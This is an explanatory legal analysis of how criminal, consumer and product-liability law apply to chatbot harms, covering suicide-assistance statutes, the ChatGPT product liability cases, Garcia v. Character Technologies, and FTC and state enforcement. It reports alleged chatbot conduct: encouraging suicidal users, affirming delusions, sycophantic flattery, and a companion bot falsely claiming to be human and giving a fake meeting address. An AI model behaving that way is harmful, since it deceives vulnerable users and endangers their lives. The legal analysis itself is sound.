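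A chatbot looks more like an accomplice than the book did, because it answers one person's questions and adapts to what that person says. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book. The plaintiffs would have had a much harder case without that concession, and a chatbot provider is unlikely to make it.

Where suicide is legal, helping with one is not aiding a crime, so most US states have made it a separate offence. California Penal Code section 401(a) makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person's suicide. The bans on advising and encouraging may be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a nurse had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's bans on advising and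 encouraging suicide as too broad, but kept the ban on assisting it, which a person can violate with words alone. In Minnesota, a chatbot's practical help to a suicidal user would therefore be more likely to be unlawful than mere approval of the user's decision.

England has no equivalent of *Brandenburg*. Under the Suicide Act 1961, as amended in 2009, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide, if they intend it to have that effect, even if nobody dies or attempts suicide. English law therefore avoids the problems of imminence and lawless action, but the problem of intent remains.

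### Commonwealth v. Carter

The closest human comparison is a Massachusetts case. In 2014, Michelle Carter, then 17, spent weeks urging her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, to kill himself, mostly by text message. On the night he died, Roy got out of the truck in which he was attempting suicide and told Carter by phone that he was scared. She told him to get back in. McHugh reports that Jay Edelson, a lawyer for Raine's parents, cites the case to argue that a company should not escape liability for words that would make a person liable.

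Massachusetts had no statute against assisting suicide, so prosecutors charged Carter with involuntary manslaughter. That charge requires wanton or reckless conduct, which is easier to prove than an intention to kill. A judge convicted her in 2017 and gave her a sentence that included 15 months in jail. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, ruling that the First Amendment does not protect words used to commit manslaughter.

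*Carter* helps plaintiffs in chatbot cases because it shows that private words to one person can amount to a homicide without meeting the *Brandenburg* test. Adam Kunz, a former lawyer who studies cults, told McHugh that coercion requires intent, which AI cannot currently have. But Carter's crime required only recklessness, which prosecutors might be able to prove against the people who run a chatbot.

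But the conviction rested on narrower facts than Edelson's comparison suggests. The trial judge found that Carter caused Roy's death by ordering him back into his truck and then failing to call for help. He did not convict her for the weeks of text messages, because he found that Roy had broken the chain of causation by leaving the truck. The finding of causation therefore depended mostly on the last few minutes, much as a finding of imminence would have. Carter also knew Roy, knew what was happening and could have phoned his family. A provider is in a similar position only if an employee reads the conversation while the user is still alive, which does not happen in most conversations.

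Chatbot cases have better evidence of what was said. Nobody recorded Carter's decisive phone call, and the court learned what she said from a message she later sent to a friend. Shamblin's family can quote ChatGPT's replies word for word.

### Using a criminal statute in a civil suit

Families can sue without waiting for a prosecutor to bring charges. Under the doctrine of *negligence per se*, a plaintiff can ask the court to treat the defendant's violation of a statute as evidence of carelessness. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence if it caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belonged to the group the statute protects. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

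Four of the suits that California has coordinated in San Francisco use section 401(a) in this way, according to a lawyers' motion described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. They concern the deaths of Amaurie Lacey, 17, Shamblin, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The Shamblin suit also invokes the state's involuntary manslaughter statute.

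The tactic lets a civil plaintiff prove the violation on the balance of probabilities, whereas a prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The statute also gives the jury a standard to judge the company by, which Mark Walters failed to provide in his defamation suit.

But section 401(a) covers only someone who acts "deliberately". The families would have to prove deliberate encouragement of suicide to gain a presumption of negligence, and a jury that believed the encouragement was deliberate would hardly need the presumption. Involuntary manslaughter requires only criminal negligence, but proving that also proves ordinary negligence. Negligence per se may therefore add little to these suits beyond letting the lawyers tell a jury that OpenAI broke a criminal law.

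California courts have also read section 401 narrowly. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued the singer and his record company. An appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the section requires direct and intentional participation in a particular suicide, and Osbourne had recorded his songs for the public. The privacy of a chat helps the plaintiff on this point, because ChatGPT's alleged reply to Shamblin went to one person, who had just said what he was about to do.

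The families must still prove that the conversations caused the deaths, and Ayanian expects the negligence claims to depend on whether they can. In California, the test is whether the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the death. OpenAI can point to any illness, loss or earlier suicide attempt in the user's life, and the answer will differ from case to case.

### Statutes that mention AI

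According to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, New Hampshire's 2025 law HB 143 prohibits certain online operators from communicating with intent to encourage, facilitate, solicit or recommend that a child "imminently engage in" self-harm, suicide, violent crime, sexual conduct or illegal use of drugs or alcohol. The law covers services that include an AI chat program or bot whose sole purpose is open-ended generative communication.

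The law makes clear that a conversation with a machine can count and, unlike *Brandenburg*, treats suicide the same way as violent crime. But it still requires intent and imminence, the two elements that fit chatbots least. It also does not cover adults such as Shamblin. A provider whose chatbot also writes software and makes images might argue that conversation is not its "sole purpose".

Texas's HB 149, also from 2025, has no age limit or imminence requirement. It makes it illegal to develop or deploy an AI system in a way meant to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime, according to MultiState. The intent must therefore be that of the people who build or run the system. The law would apply to a company that built a chatbot to recruit terrorists, but probably not to one that built a friendly chatbot and paid too little attention to what it told suicidal users.

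### Who could have the guilty mind?

When a user attacks other people, the user is the obvious person to prosecute, and Ikner is awaiting trial. His guilt would not clear anyone who helped him. In a suicide, however, the user is the victim. A user who kills someone and then dies, as Stein-Erik Soelberg did after killing his mother, cannot be prosecuted.

No employee of the provider wrote the answers, but employees chose how to train the model and when to release it. WLRN quotes James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, asking about OpenAI's executives: "What designs? What intentionality was there?" He also asked how aware they were of the crimes. Knowing that a chatbot sometimes encourages violence is very different from wanting a particular person to commit murder. Car executives know that some of their cars will kill people, but that doesn't mean they intend the deaths. A prosecutor would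 have a better chance of proving recklessness. If an employee saw test results showing that a model regularly encouraged suicidal users to kill themselves, and released it anyway without a good reason, a prosecutor could argue that they consciously ignored a serious risk.

American courts disagree about how to use employees' states of mind to decide whether a company is guilty of a crime. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors add together what different employees knew. The highest court in Massachusetts refused to do this for manslaughter in *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), a case about a nursing home resident who died after leaving the building in her wheelchair. It held that the company could be guilty only if at least one employee was. Under that rule, prosecutors could not simply treat OpenAI as they treated Carter.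 They would need to find at least one reckless employee in a company where one team trains the model, another designs the product and a third handles safety.

Indiana prosecutors tried something similar with an ordinary product, charging Ford with reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto, whose fuel tank critics considered dangerous. The case reached a jury, which acquitted Ford in 1980.

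The chatbot itself is the least useful defendant, because a court cannot jail it or make it pay a fine. Holding the company responsible for the chatbot's crimes, as if the chatbot were its employee, would again raise the question of whether the chatbot intended anything.

In many cases, nobody may have had the guilty mind that the offence requires, even though the same words from a friend would have been a crime. Families can still bring ordinary negligence and product claims, which require no intent. But prosecutors have little to charge unless they can prove recklessness or legislators write an offence that depends on something other than a guilty mind.

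### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida is testing how far existing law goes. Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on April 21, 2026, after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. "[I]f ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

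The first subpoena shows that his office is trying to identify individuals who may be responsible. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, threats of self-harm and reporting crimes to the police, with the date of every change since March 2024. They also asked for a chart of executives and managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and a list of employees working on ChatGPT. From these records, they could work out who was in charge of each policy at the time. That could help prove what someone knew, but it would not by itself show that anyone wanted Ikner to succeed.

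Uthmeier's office later added the murders of two University of South Florida doctoral students to its investigation, after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT. The investigation was still going on in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, and prosecutors had not announced charges against OpenAI.

The state is also pursuing a civil suit, filed in June, and news coverage sometimes confuses the two. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) makes clear that Florida's September 28 motion to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards is part of the civil suit. A judge could grant it without finding that anyone had committed a crime.

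Uthmeier wants a new criminal law, which suggests he doubts that the existing law on accomplices will be enough. CBS News reports that his proposal would apply to companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings when the chatbot takes part in a crime. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. Basing liability on control might avoid the need to prove a guilty mind, but it could also make a company criminally liable for an answer it had taken every reasonable step to prevent. Much depends on the wording, and WLRN reported in September that nobody had drafted it yet. The legislature cannot consider the idea before March 2027 unless the governor or legislators call a special session.

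### Canada's dispute over its Criminal Code

Canadian politicians are having the same argument about the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In September, after *Mother Jones* published details of the perpetrator's conversations with ChatGPT, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code. Sharma said the right changes would create "a clear line to accountability" and so change how AI companies behave, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026).

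The office of Sean Fraser, the federal justice minister, answered that criminal law is already "technology-neutral" and applies to tech companies as it does to others. It also pointed to Bill C-34, a digital safety bill that would require chatbot companies to act responsibly, reduce the risk of harmful content and have procedures for users in crisis. The bill had not become law when the dispute began, and it does not amend the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agreed with Fraser's office, telling The Canadian Press that existing offences and the bill's duties would together give police and prosecutors adequate tools.

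Canada's existing offences reach further than most American ones. *Counselling* an offence means encouraging or advising someone to commit it, and it is a crime even if the other person never commits the offence. In *R. v. Hamilton* (2005), Canada's Supreme Court held that a person can be guilty of counselling without intending the offence to be committed, if they know of an unjustified risk that the other person is likely to commit it as a result. The Criminal Code also makes it a crime to counsel suicide, whether or not the person dies.

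The Code also makes it easier to prosecute companies. For crimes of negligence, it lets a court combine the conduct of several employees, which the Massachusetts court refused to do. The prosecution must also show that a responsible senior officer fell far below the standard of care that could have prevented the crime. These rules make Diab's argument stronger than it first appears. A company can commit criminal negligence by failing to do something the law requires, if the failure shows reckless disregard for people's lives. Bill C-34 would create such requirements, so it could work with the Code as it stands.

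Sharma's side has a point about counselling, however, because a technology-neutral law can still be written on the assumption that a human did the counselling. For offences that require more than negligence, the Code generally attributes a crime to a company through a senior officer who took part in it, directed staff to commit it, or knew that they were committing it and failed to stop them. None of these clearly covers an answer that no employee wrote or saw. Criminal negligence would not cover every such case, because it requires a death or an injury. If a chatbot urged a user to attack a school and the police stopped the user before anyone was hurt, a person who had sent the same messages could face a counselling charge, but it is doubtful that the company could.

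Bill C-34 also could not lead to a conviction over Tumbler Ridge itself, because Canada's constitution forbids convicting someone for an act that was not a crime when they did it. The police investigation concerns the shooting and has not publicly targeted OpenAI. It was still active in July 2026, according to the RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation and recent announcement* (2026). Ed Hitchins, a local reporter, noted that the police had not ruled out charges but did not say who might face them.

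## How do consumer and product law treat answers that differ for each user?

A company can break consumer law without anyone there having a guilty mind, sometimes in a single conversation. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's rules did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

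The case had what a consumer claim usually needs. The chatbot made a *representation*, a claim that a customer might act on. Courts judge a representation by how a *reasonable consumer* would understand it, and the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of an airline's website against another. Moffatt *relied* on the chatbot's answer by buying the ticket, and the *loss* was the difference in price. A screenshot proved what the chatbot had written.

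General-purpose chatbots are harder to fit into this scheme. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If true, he relied on the answers and suffered a grave loss. But OpenAI does not sell treatment for blood clots, whereas Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares. OpenAI can argue that no reasonable person would take an answer about symptoms as a promise from the company.

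Claims that a chatbot makes about itself are closer to ordinary consumer deception. US senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about a Mr Wongbandue, who had trouble focusing after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly assured him that he was talking to a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet. This misled him about one of the most basic facts about the product, whether it was human.

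### Does one private answer count?

The answer depends on the statute. The Lanham Act, the main US federal law that businesses use against false advertising, covers only "commercial advertising or promotion", and courts generally require the statement to reach a substantial part of the market. In *Fashion Boutique v. Fendi* (2002), a New Jersey shop complained that staff at Fendi's New York store had disparaged its goods to customers. A federal appeals court held that 27 such remarks, in a market of thousands of customers, did not amount to advertising. A small audience can be enough in a small market. In *Seven-Up v. Coca-Cola* (1996), a sales presentation to 11 bottlers counted as promotion because there were so few bottlers to persuade.

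Even a falsehood that reached thousands of chatbot users might fall outside the Act because it isn't advertising. For example, an AI summary that wrongly says a solar installer settled a fraud case doesn't advertise anything. The Act would be more relevant if a chatbot recommended its provider's product while disparaging a rival's, but the rival would need evidence of many such answers. Misled consumers cannot sue under the Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that a plaintiff must have suffered a commercial injury.

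Section 5 of the FTC Act has no such audience requirement, so a false assurance given to one lonely user can be deceptive. The Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone relied on the claim or lost money. If a business aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or sick people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

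However, only the FTC can enforce section 5, and it must act in the public interest. In *FTC v. Klesner* (1929), the Supreme Court threw out a case over a shop's name because it was essentially a quarrel between two traders. A single wrong answer is unlikely to justify a federal case unless it reflects something the provider does repeatedly.

Every US state has a law against deceptive or unfair business practices, and most let customers sue. These laws often cover a lie told in person to a single customer, but many require a financial loss. In a private suit under California's Unfair Competition Law, for instance, the plaintiff must have lost money or property. A chatbot subscriber may be able to cite the subscription fee, but someone who used a free chatbot must show another loss, such as money spent relying on a false answer.

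EU law is the clearest about statements made to a single consumer. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for his billing period, so he paid for service he no longer wanted. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was a misleading practice under the directive on unfair commercial practices, even though it affected only one person and he could have found the right date himself, and even if the company had not meant to mislead him. The directive requires the practice to be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. A chatbot's false statement about its own subscription would surely meet that requirement, but it is less clear that bad advice about a rash would.

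### Why users struggle to sue together

If a chatbot's wrong tax advice costs 50,000 people $300 each, they lose $15 million in total, but few of them would hire a lawyer to recover $300. A *class action* lets one or two people sue on behalf of everyone. In a US federal court, a class seeking damages must show that the questions its members have in common predominate over their individual ones.

Food labels suit class actions well because every buyer sees the same words on the box. The 50,000 chatbot users asked about different incomes and deductions, and their answers were worded differently. Some answers may have advised asking an accountant, and some users may have done so. A court would have to read each transcript to determine whether the answer was false, then ask the user what they did with it. In *Castano v. American Tobacco* (1996), a federal appeals court decertified a huge class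 of smokers partly because each might have relied differently on what the tobacco companies said, even though those companies had advertised nationally.

California is more generous to plaintiffs in class actions. In *In re Tobacco II* (2009), the state's supreme court held that only the named plaintiffs have to prove reliance under the Unfair Competition Law. But the ruling helps plaintiffs most when the company exposed everyone to much the same message. Companies can also block class actions by contract. OpenAI's terms for US users have included an agreement to arbitrate disputes individually, and the US Supreme Court generally enforces such clauses.

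Recent proposed class actions against OpenAI avoid the problem because they don't concern the chatbot's answers. In September 2026, two users sued over what OpenAI had told customers about privacy, alleging that it misled them because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Bernard and Hendrix report that a mother and her two children filed another proposed class action in October over the collection of children's data. As far as the reports show, no court has ruled on whether these plaintiffs can represent a class, but both cases centre on the company's conduct towards large groups.

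### Suing over the design

People with serious injuries can afford to sue individually, but claims over a chatbot's words face an old rule about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

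Lawyers for injured users therefore argue that the chatbot itself is defective, an approach they learned from social media cases. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after a car carrying three young men crashed while one of them was using the feature. The appeals court let the claim proceed because it concerned how Snap built the app and did not depend on what anyone had posted.

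A *design defect* is a flaw in how a product is built that makes it unreasonably dangerous, whatever it says in any one conversation. The theory turns the variety of answers into much less of an obstacle, since every user of the same model version talks to the same underlying system. The petition behind the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which brought the first ChatGPT injury cases together, lists these features as defects:

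- a persistent memory that stores intimate details about the user
- human-like mannerisms that convey empathy
- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user feels or believes
- a tendency to keep the conversation going over many turns
- constant availability, which can displace human relationships

The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote the petition, and The Volokh Conspiracy rightly calls it a partisan presentation. All eight cases in the petition involve GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and deaths or injuries from April 2025 onwards.

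The plaintiffs combine three kinds of claim, which require different proof. For *strict liability* over a design defect, they do not have to show that OpenAI was careless. In California, they can prove the defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, they can show that its design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This second option, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), helps plaintiffs because the company holds most of the technical evidence.

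A *failure to warn* claim concerns risks that the company knew about or could have known about given the science of the time. The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes warns people about wrong facts, but it does not warn parents that a child might become dependent on the chatbot or that it might affirm a delusion. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. A user who is already delusional might well ignore one, so the claim is probably stronger where a parent could have acted on it. Mathias Habib's father makes this argument, telling reporters that his son would not have touched ChatGPT had he known of a risk, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

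The *negligence* claims concern how OpenAI tested and released the model. Fortune (2025) reported that seven suits filed in November 2025 allege OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Because negligence also applies to services, OpenAI could still have to defend itself against these claims even if it persuaded a court that ChatGPT is not a product.

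### How would anyone prove a safer design?

Many states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that this argument may not suit language models, because no programmer wrote the code for a particular answer. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses certain words over others.

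A plaintiff doesn't need to explain every word of a model's answer. Engineers can run two versions of a model through thousands of test conversations and compare how often each one encourages a suicidal user. OpenAI has also shown that it can change such behaviour. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

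This evidence would help show that a less sycophantic model was feasible, but not that a particular person would have lived if they had used one. A plaintiff could send the same messages to both versions many times, but the user would have replied differently to different answers, and the plaintiff cannot reproduce those replies.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on these questions came from Florida. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI chatbots modelled on *Game of Thrones* characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims, including strict liability, negligence and deceptive practices.

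Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a service. Conway held that it was a product for Garcia's claims insofar as they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than ideas or expressions within it. The company also argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway accepted that it could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained to her satisfaction why words that a language model strings together should count.

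Conway left open, for later in the case, whether chatbots have free speech protection, though news coverage sometimes presents her decision as a ruling that they have none. In July 2025, she refused to let the company take the issue to an appeals court early. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so she never returned to it. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. A settlement does not establish a defect or causation, and other courts do not have to follow Conway's reasoning.

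Courts had already split over whether social media apps are products. National Law Review contrasts a California judge who considered Facebook closer to a service with a federal judge who assessed each challenged function separately. It notes that OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service". The EU's revised Product Liability Directive avoids this dispute by expressly including software.

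### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

California is now the main test of the design theory. Lawyers petitioned to coordinate eight cases, and four more followed before the hearing. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy approved coordination of all twelve as proceeding number 5431. He left out a thirteenth, Taylor Rose Knowlton's, because the court had no information that her lawyers had given proper notice. The total had reached 33 by December 1, according to Focal News. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers told the court in July they expected at least 50.

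*Coordination* puts cases from different courts before one judge but leaves each plaintiff with a separate claim, so it suits chatbot injuries better than a class action does. The lawyers can share the common work, which by the petition's estimate would include questioning at least 20 company employees and 15 experts. The cases need not all go to the same trial, and a jury can still consider what one person read and why they died.

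The legal threshold for coordinating cases is low. The petition relied on *McGhan Medical v. Superior Court* (1992), in which an appeals court favoured coordinating about 600 breast implant cases even though they involved different manufacturers and designs. So Murphy's order doesn't mean he thought ChatGPT was defective. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's parents and the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother opposed it. The order led to a pause in all twelve cases, including the Raines', which was the oldest, until another judge took over.

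That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is now also a defendant. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central dispute on December 1. The coordination order does not settle the families' claims about defects, warnings and causation, which remain allegations.

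### Lyons and the limits of a shared design

Even one conversation history can raise two different questions about the same design. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid beliefs over hundreds of hours, including that his mother was trying to kill him, before he killed her and himself. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's suit or pause it until the mother's estate had finished its own case in state court.

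In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to let OpenAI avoid federal claims over a murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o caused the mother's death by encouraging delusions and harm to others was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's death by encouraging self-harm. He made the same point about warnings, since OpenAI might have known of one risk and not the other, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

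*Lyons* concerns which court may hear the claims, and Seeborg did not find OpenAI liable for either death. But his reasoning complicates the petition's design theory, which treats deaths, delusions and dependency as results of the same defective features. If Seeborg is right, a finding that GPT-4o encouraged suicide would not settle whether it encouraged violence, and plaintiffs may need separate evidence for each kind of harm.

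### Speech, causation and misuse

OpenAI and other providers can argue that a lawsuit over design is really about speech. Courts have often refused to hold publishers responsible for violence by their audience. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by the families of three girls killed in a school shooting against the makers of video games and films that the gunman had enjoyed. The speech argument has some force against the defects listed in the California petition. A provider can add an age check or shorten a chatbot's memory without changing the opinions in its answers. But sycophancy is in the wording of the answers, so requiring a less sycophantic model means requiring different answers.

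Conway's distinction could therefore weaken the families' cases, because their strongest evidence is often about flattery and encouragement. They can reply that the law already holds people liable for careless words in some one-to-one relationships. A doctor who tells a patient to ignore chest pain cannot escape a malpractice suit by arguing that the advice was speech. Whether a chatbot is more like the doctor or the video game probably depends on what the provider built it to do and how personal the advice was.

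To prove causation under the design theory, the families must also connect the injury to a particular feature. If the user harms somebody else, the provider can also argue that it could not have foreseen the crime, as OpenAI does over the Florida State University shooting. That argument is weaker once someone has warned the company about a named user. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it again to plan threats. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the ex-boyfriend's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Kahn had not decided whether OpenAI was responsible for the earlier harassment.

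OpenAI also blamed misuse in its answer to the Raines, pointing to terms that require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid them to use ChatGPT for self-harm or get around its safeguards. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, though a jury can reduce the damages if the user was partly at fault. A maker can foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of use. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October add that some safeguards are easy to get around and that the company gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+, as Bernard and Hendrix describe. Those ratings will make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not foresee use by 13-year-olds.

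### What the FTC has done

The FTC could pursue deceptive chatbots without facing most of these obstacles, but so far it has mainly gathered information. In September 2025, it voted 3-0 to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. According to the FTC, the questions covered how the companies enforce their own rules, such as age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

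The FTC had not yet issued the report in June 2026, when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the report would inform the agency's enforcement strategy. He signalled that the agency would start cautiously, and argued that legislators needed better evidence than anecdotes and high-profile incidents. The orders could supply such evidence, since each company can see far more conversations than any plaintiff can, but the study itself does not compensate users.

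The agency has political reasons for caution too. In 1978, it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. The *Washington Post* mocked it as a "national nanny" and Congress cut back its powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts.

When the FTC has acted over a chatbot's quality, it has targeted the company's advertising claims. DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer, and the FTC accused it of claiming without evidence that the service could match a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and the order became final in 2025. The FTC did not have to work out which customers had received bad legal answers, because they had all seen the same sales pitch.

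### State attorneys general

Several states are using the same approach on a larger scale. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, bringing ten consumer-protection counts and seeking to hold Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. These eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but they filed separately, so nine state courts may now answer many of the same questions differently.

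The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix report that the alleged harms range from encouraging suicide and violence to giving bad medical and tax advice. In this claim, the answers are evidence that OpenAI's public statements were false. A state does not have to show that a user relied on each answer, and it can ask for penalties and changes that benefit people who never discovered a harm.

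Some of those public statements will be easier to attack than others. Courts often dismiss vague praise as *puffery*, sales talk that no reasonable buyer takes as fact, and OpenAI may argue that "trustworthy and reliable" falls into this category. An age rating is more specific, and parents plausibly act on it. The states also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. That pledge is specific too, but a court may doubt that many parents chose ChatGPT because of it. OpenAI can also argue that a product with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in some tragedies even if it is reasonably safe, and that a few terrible transcripts cannot show how common such answers are.

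Florida has asked a court to go furthest. The temporary injunction it requested in September would limit the development of new models and, as Stan reports, keep minors off ChatGPT. In the request, Uthmeier argued that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology, according to Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. Earlier that month, a federal judge had sent the suit back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. That ruling decided where Florida could bring its claims, and the accusations of deception remain unproven.

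A state with a good case may still recover little if the company goes bankrupt first. Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued, and found potential violations of consumer and privacy law. By October 2026 the company was in bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general then filed a notice in the bankruptcy court, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' use, and asked for protection of users' private conversations, which a buyer could acquire along with the business.

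## Who can obtain the conversation as evidence?

A company that buys Character.AI's business could acquire conversations that a dead user's parents would struggle to access. A claimant's access depends mainly on whose account holds the conversation and how soon the claimant asks for it.

### A living user

Most living users can get the transcript without a lawyer. ChatGPT users can request a download of their data, including their conversation history and uploaded files (BGR, *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT*). In the EU, the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, usually within a month.

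A download is better evidence than a screenshot, because anyone can edit a web page in their browser before taking a screenshot. But the user can edit the download too, so if the provider disputes the text, the court will want the provider's copy. Users normally cannot download the rest of the log, such as the hidden instructions and any warnings that an automated safety system attached to the chat. Employees' messages to each other about those warnings usually come out only in discovery.

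OpenAI says it removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Someone who deletes their chats out of embarrassment may have destroyed the best evidence before they see a lawyer. The usual precaution is a letter warning the company of a lawsuit, because a US company that can reasonably expect to be sued must keep the relevant records. If it loses them anyway, a federal court can tell jurors to assume the records would have hurt the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

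Police can more simply ask the company to preserve a user's data. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to do this for up to 90 days when officials make a valid request, and for another 90 if they ask again. The policy expressly excludes requests from users and civil litigants.

### The Stored Communications Act

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 may be the main obstacle for anyone other than the user who wants the chats. It forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from disclosing the contents, with listed exceptions. For example, a company may give a message to its sender or recipient, or to anyone else with the sender's consent. No exception covers a civil *subpoena*, a demand for evidence in a private lawsuit. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple subpoenaed a news site's email provider to find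 out who had leaked its plans to the site. A California appeals court held that the Act barred the subpoena.

The Act therefore matters most when the provider is not a party to the suit. If the victim of an assault sues only the attacker, OpenAI can refuse to hand over the attacker's chats. The victim has to demand them from the attacker, who cannot use the Act to avoid producing their own messages. The Act lets a provider tell private litigants who holds an account, since a name is not "contents", but this is little help to a claimant who needs to read the chats to learn which account matters.

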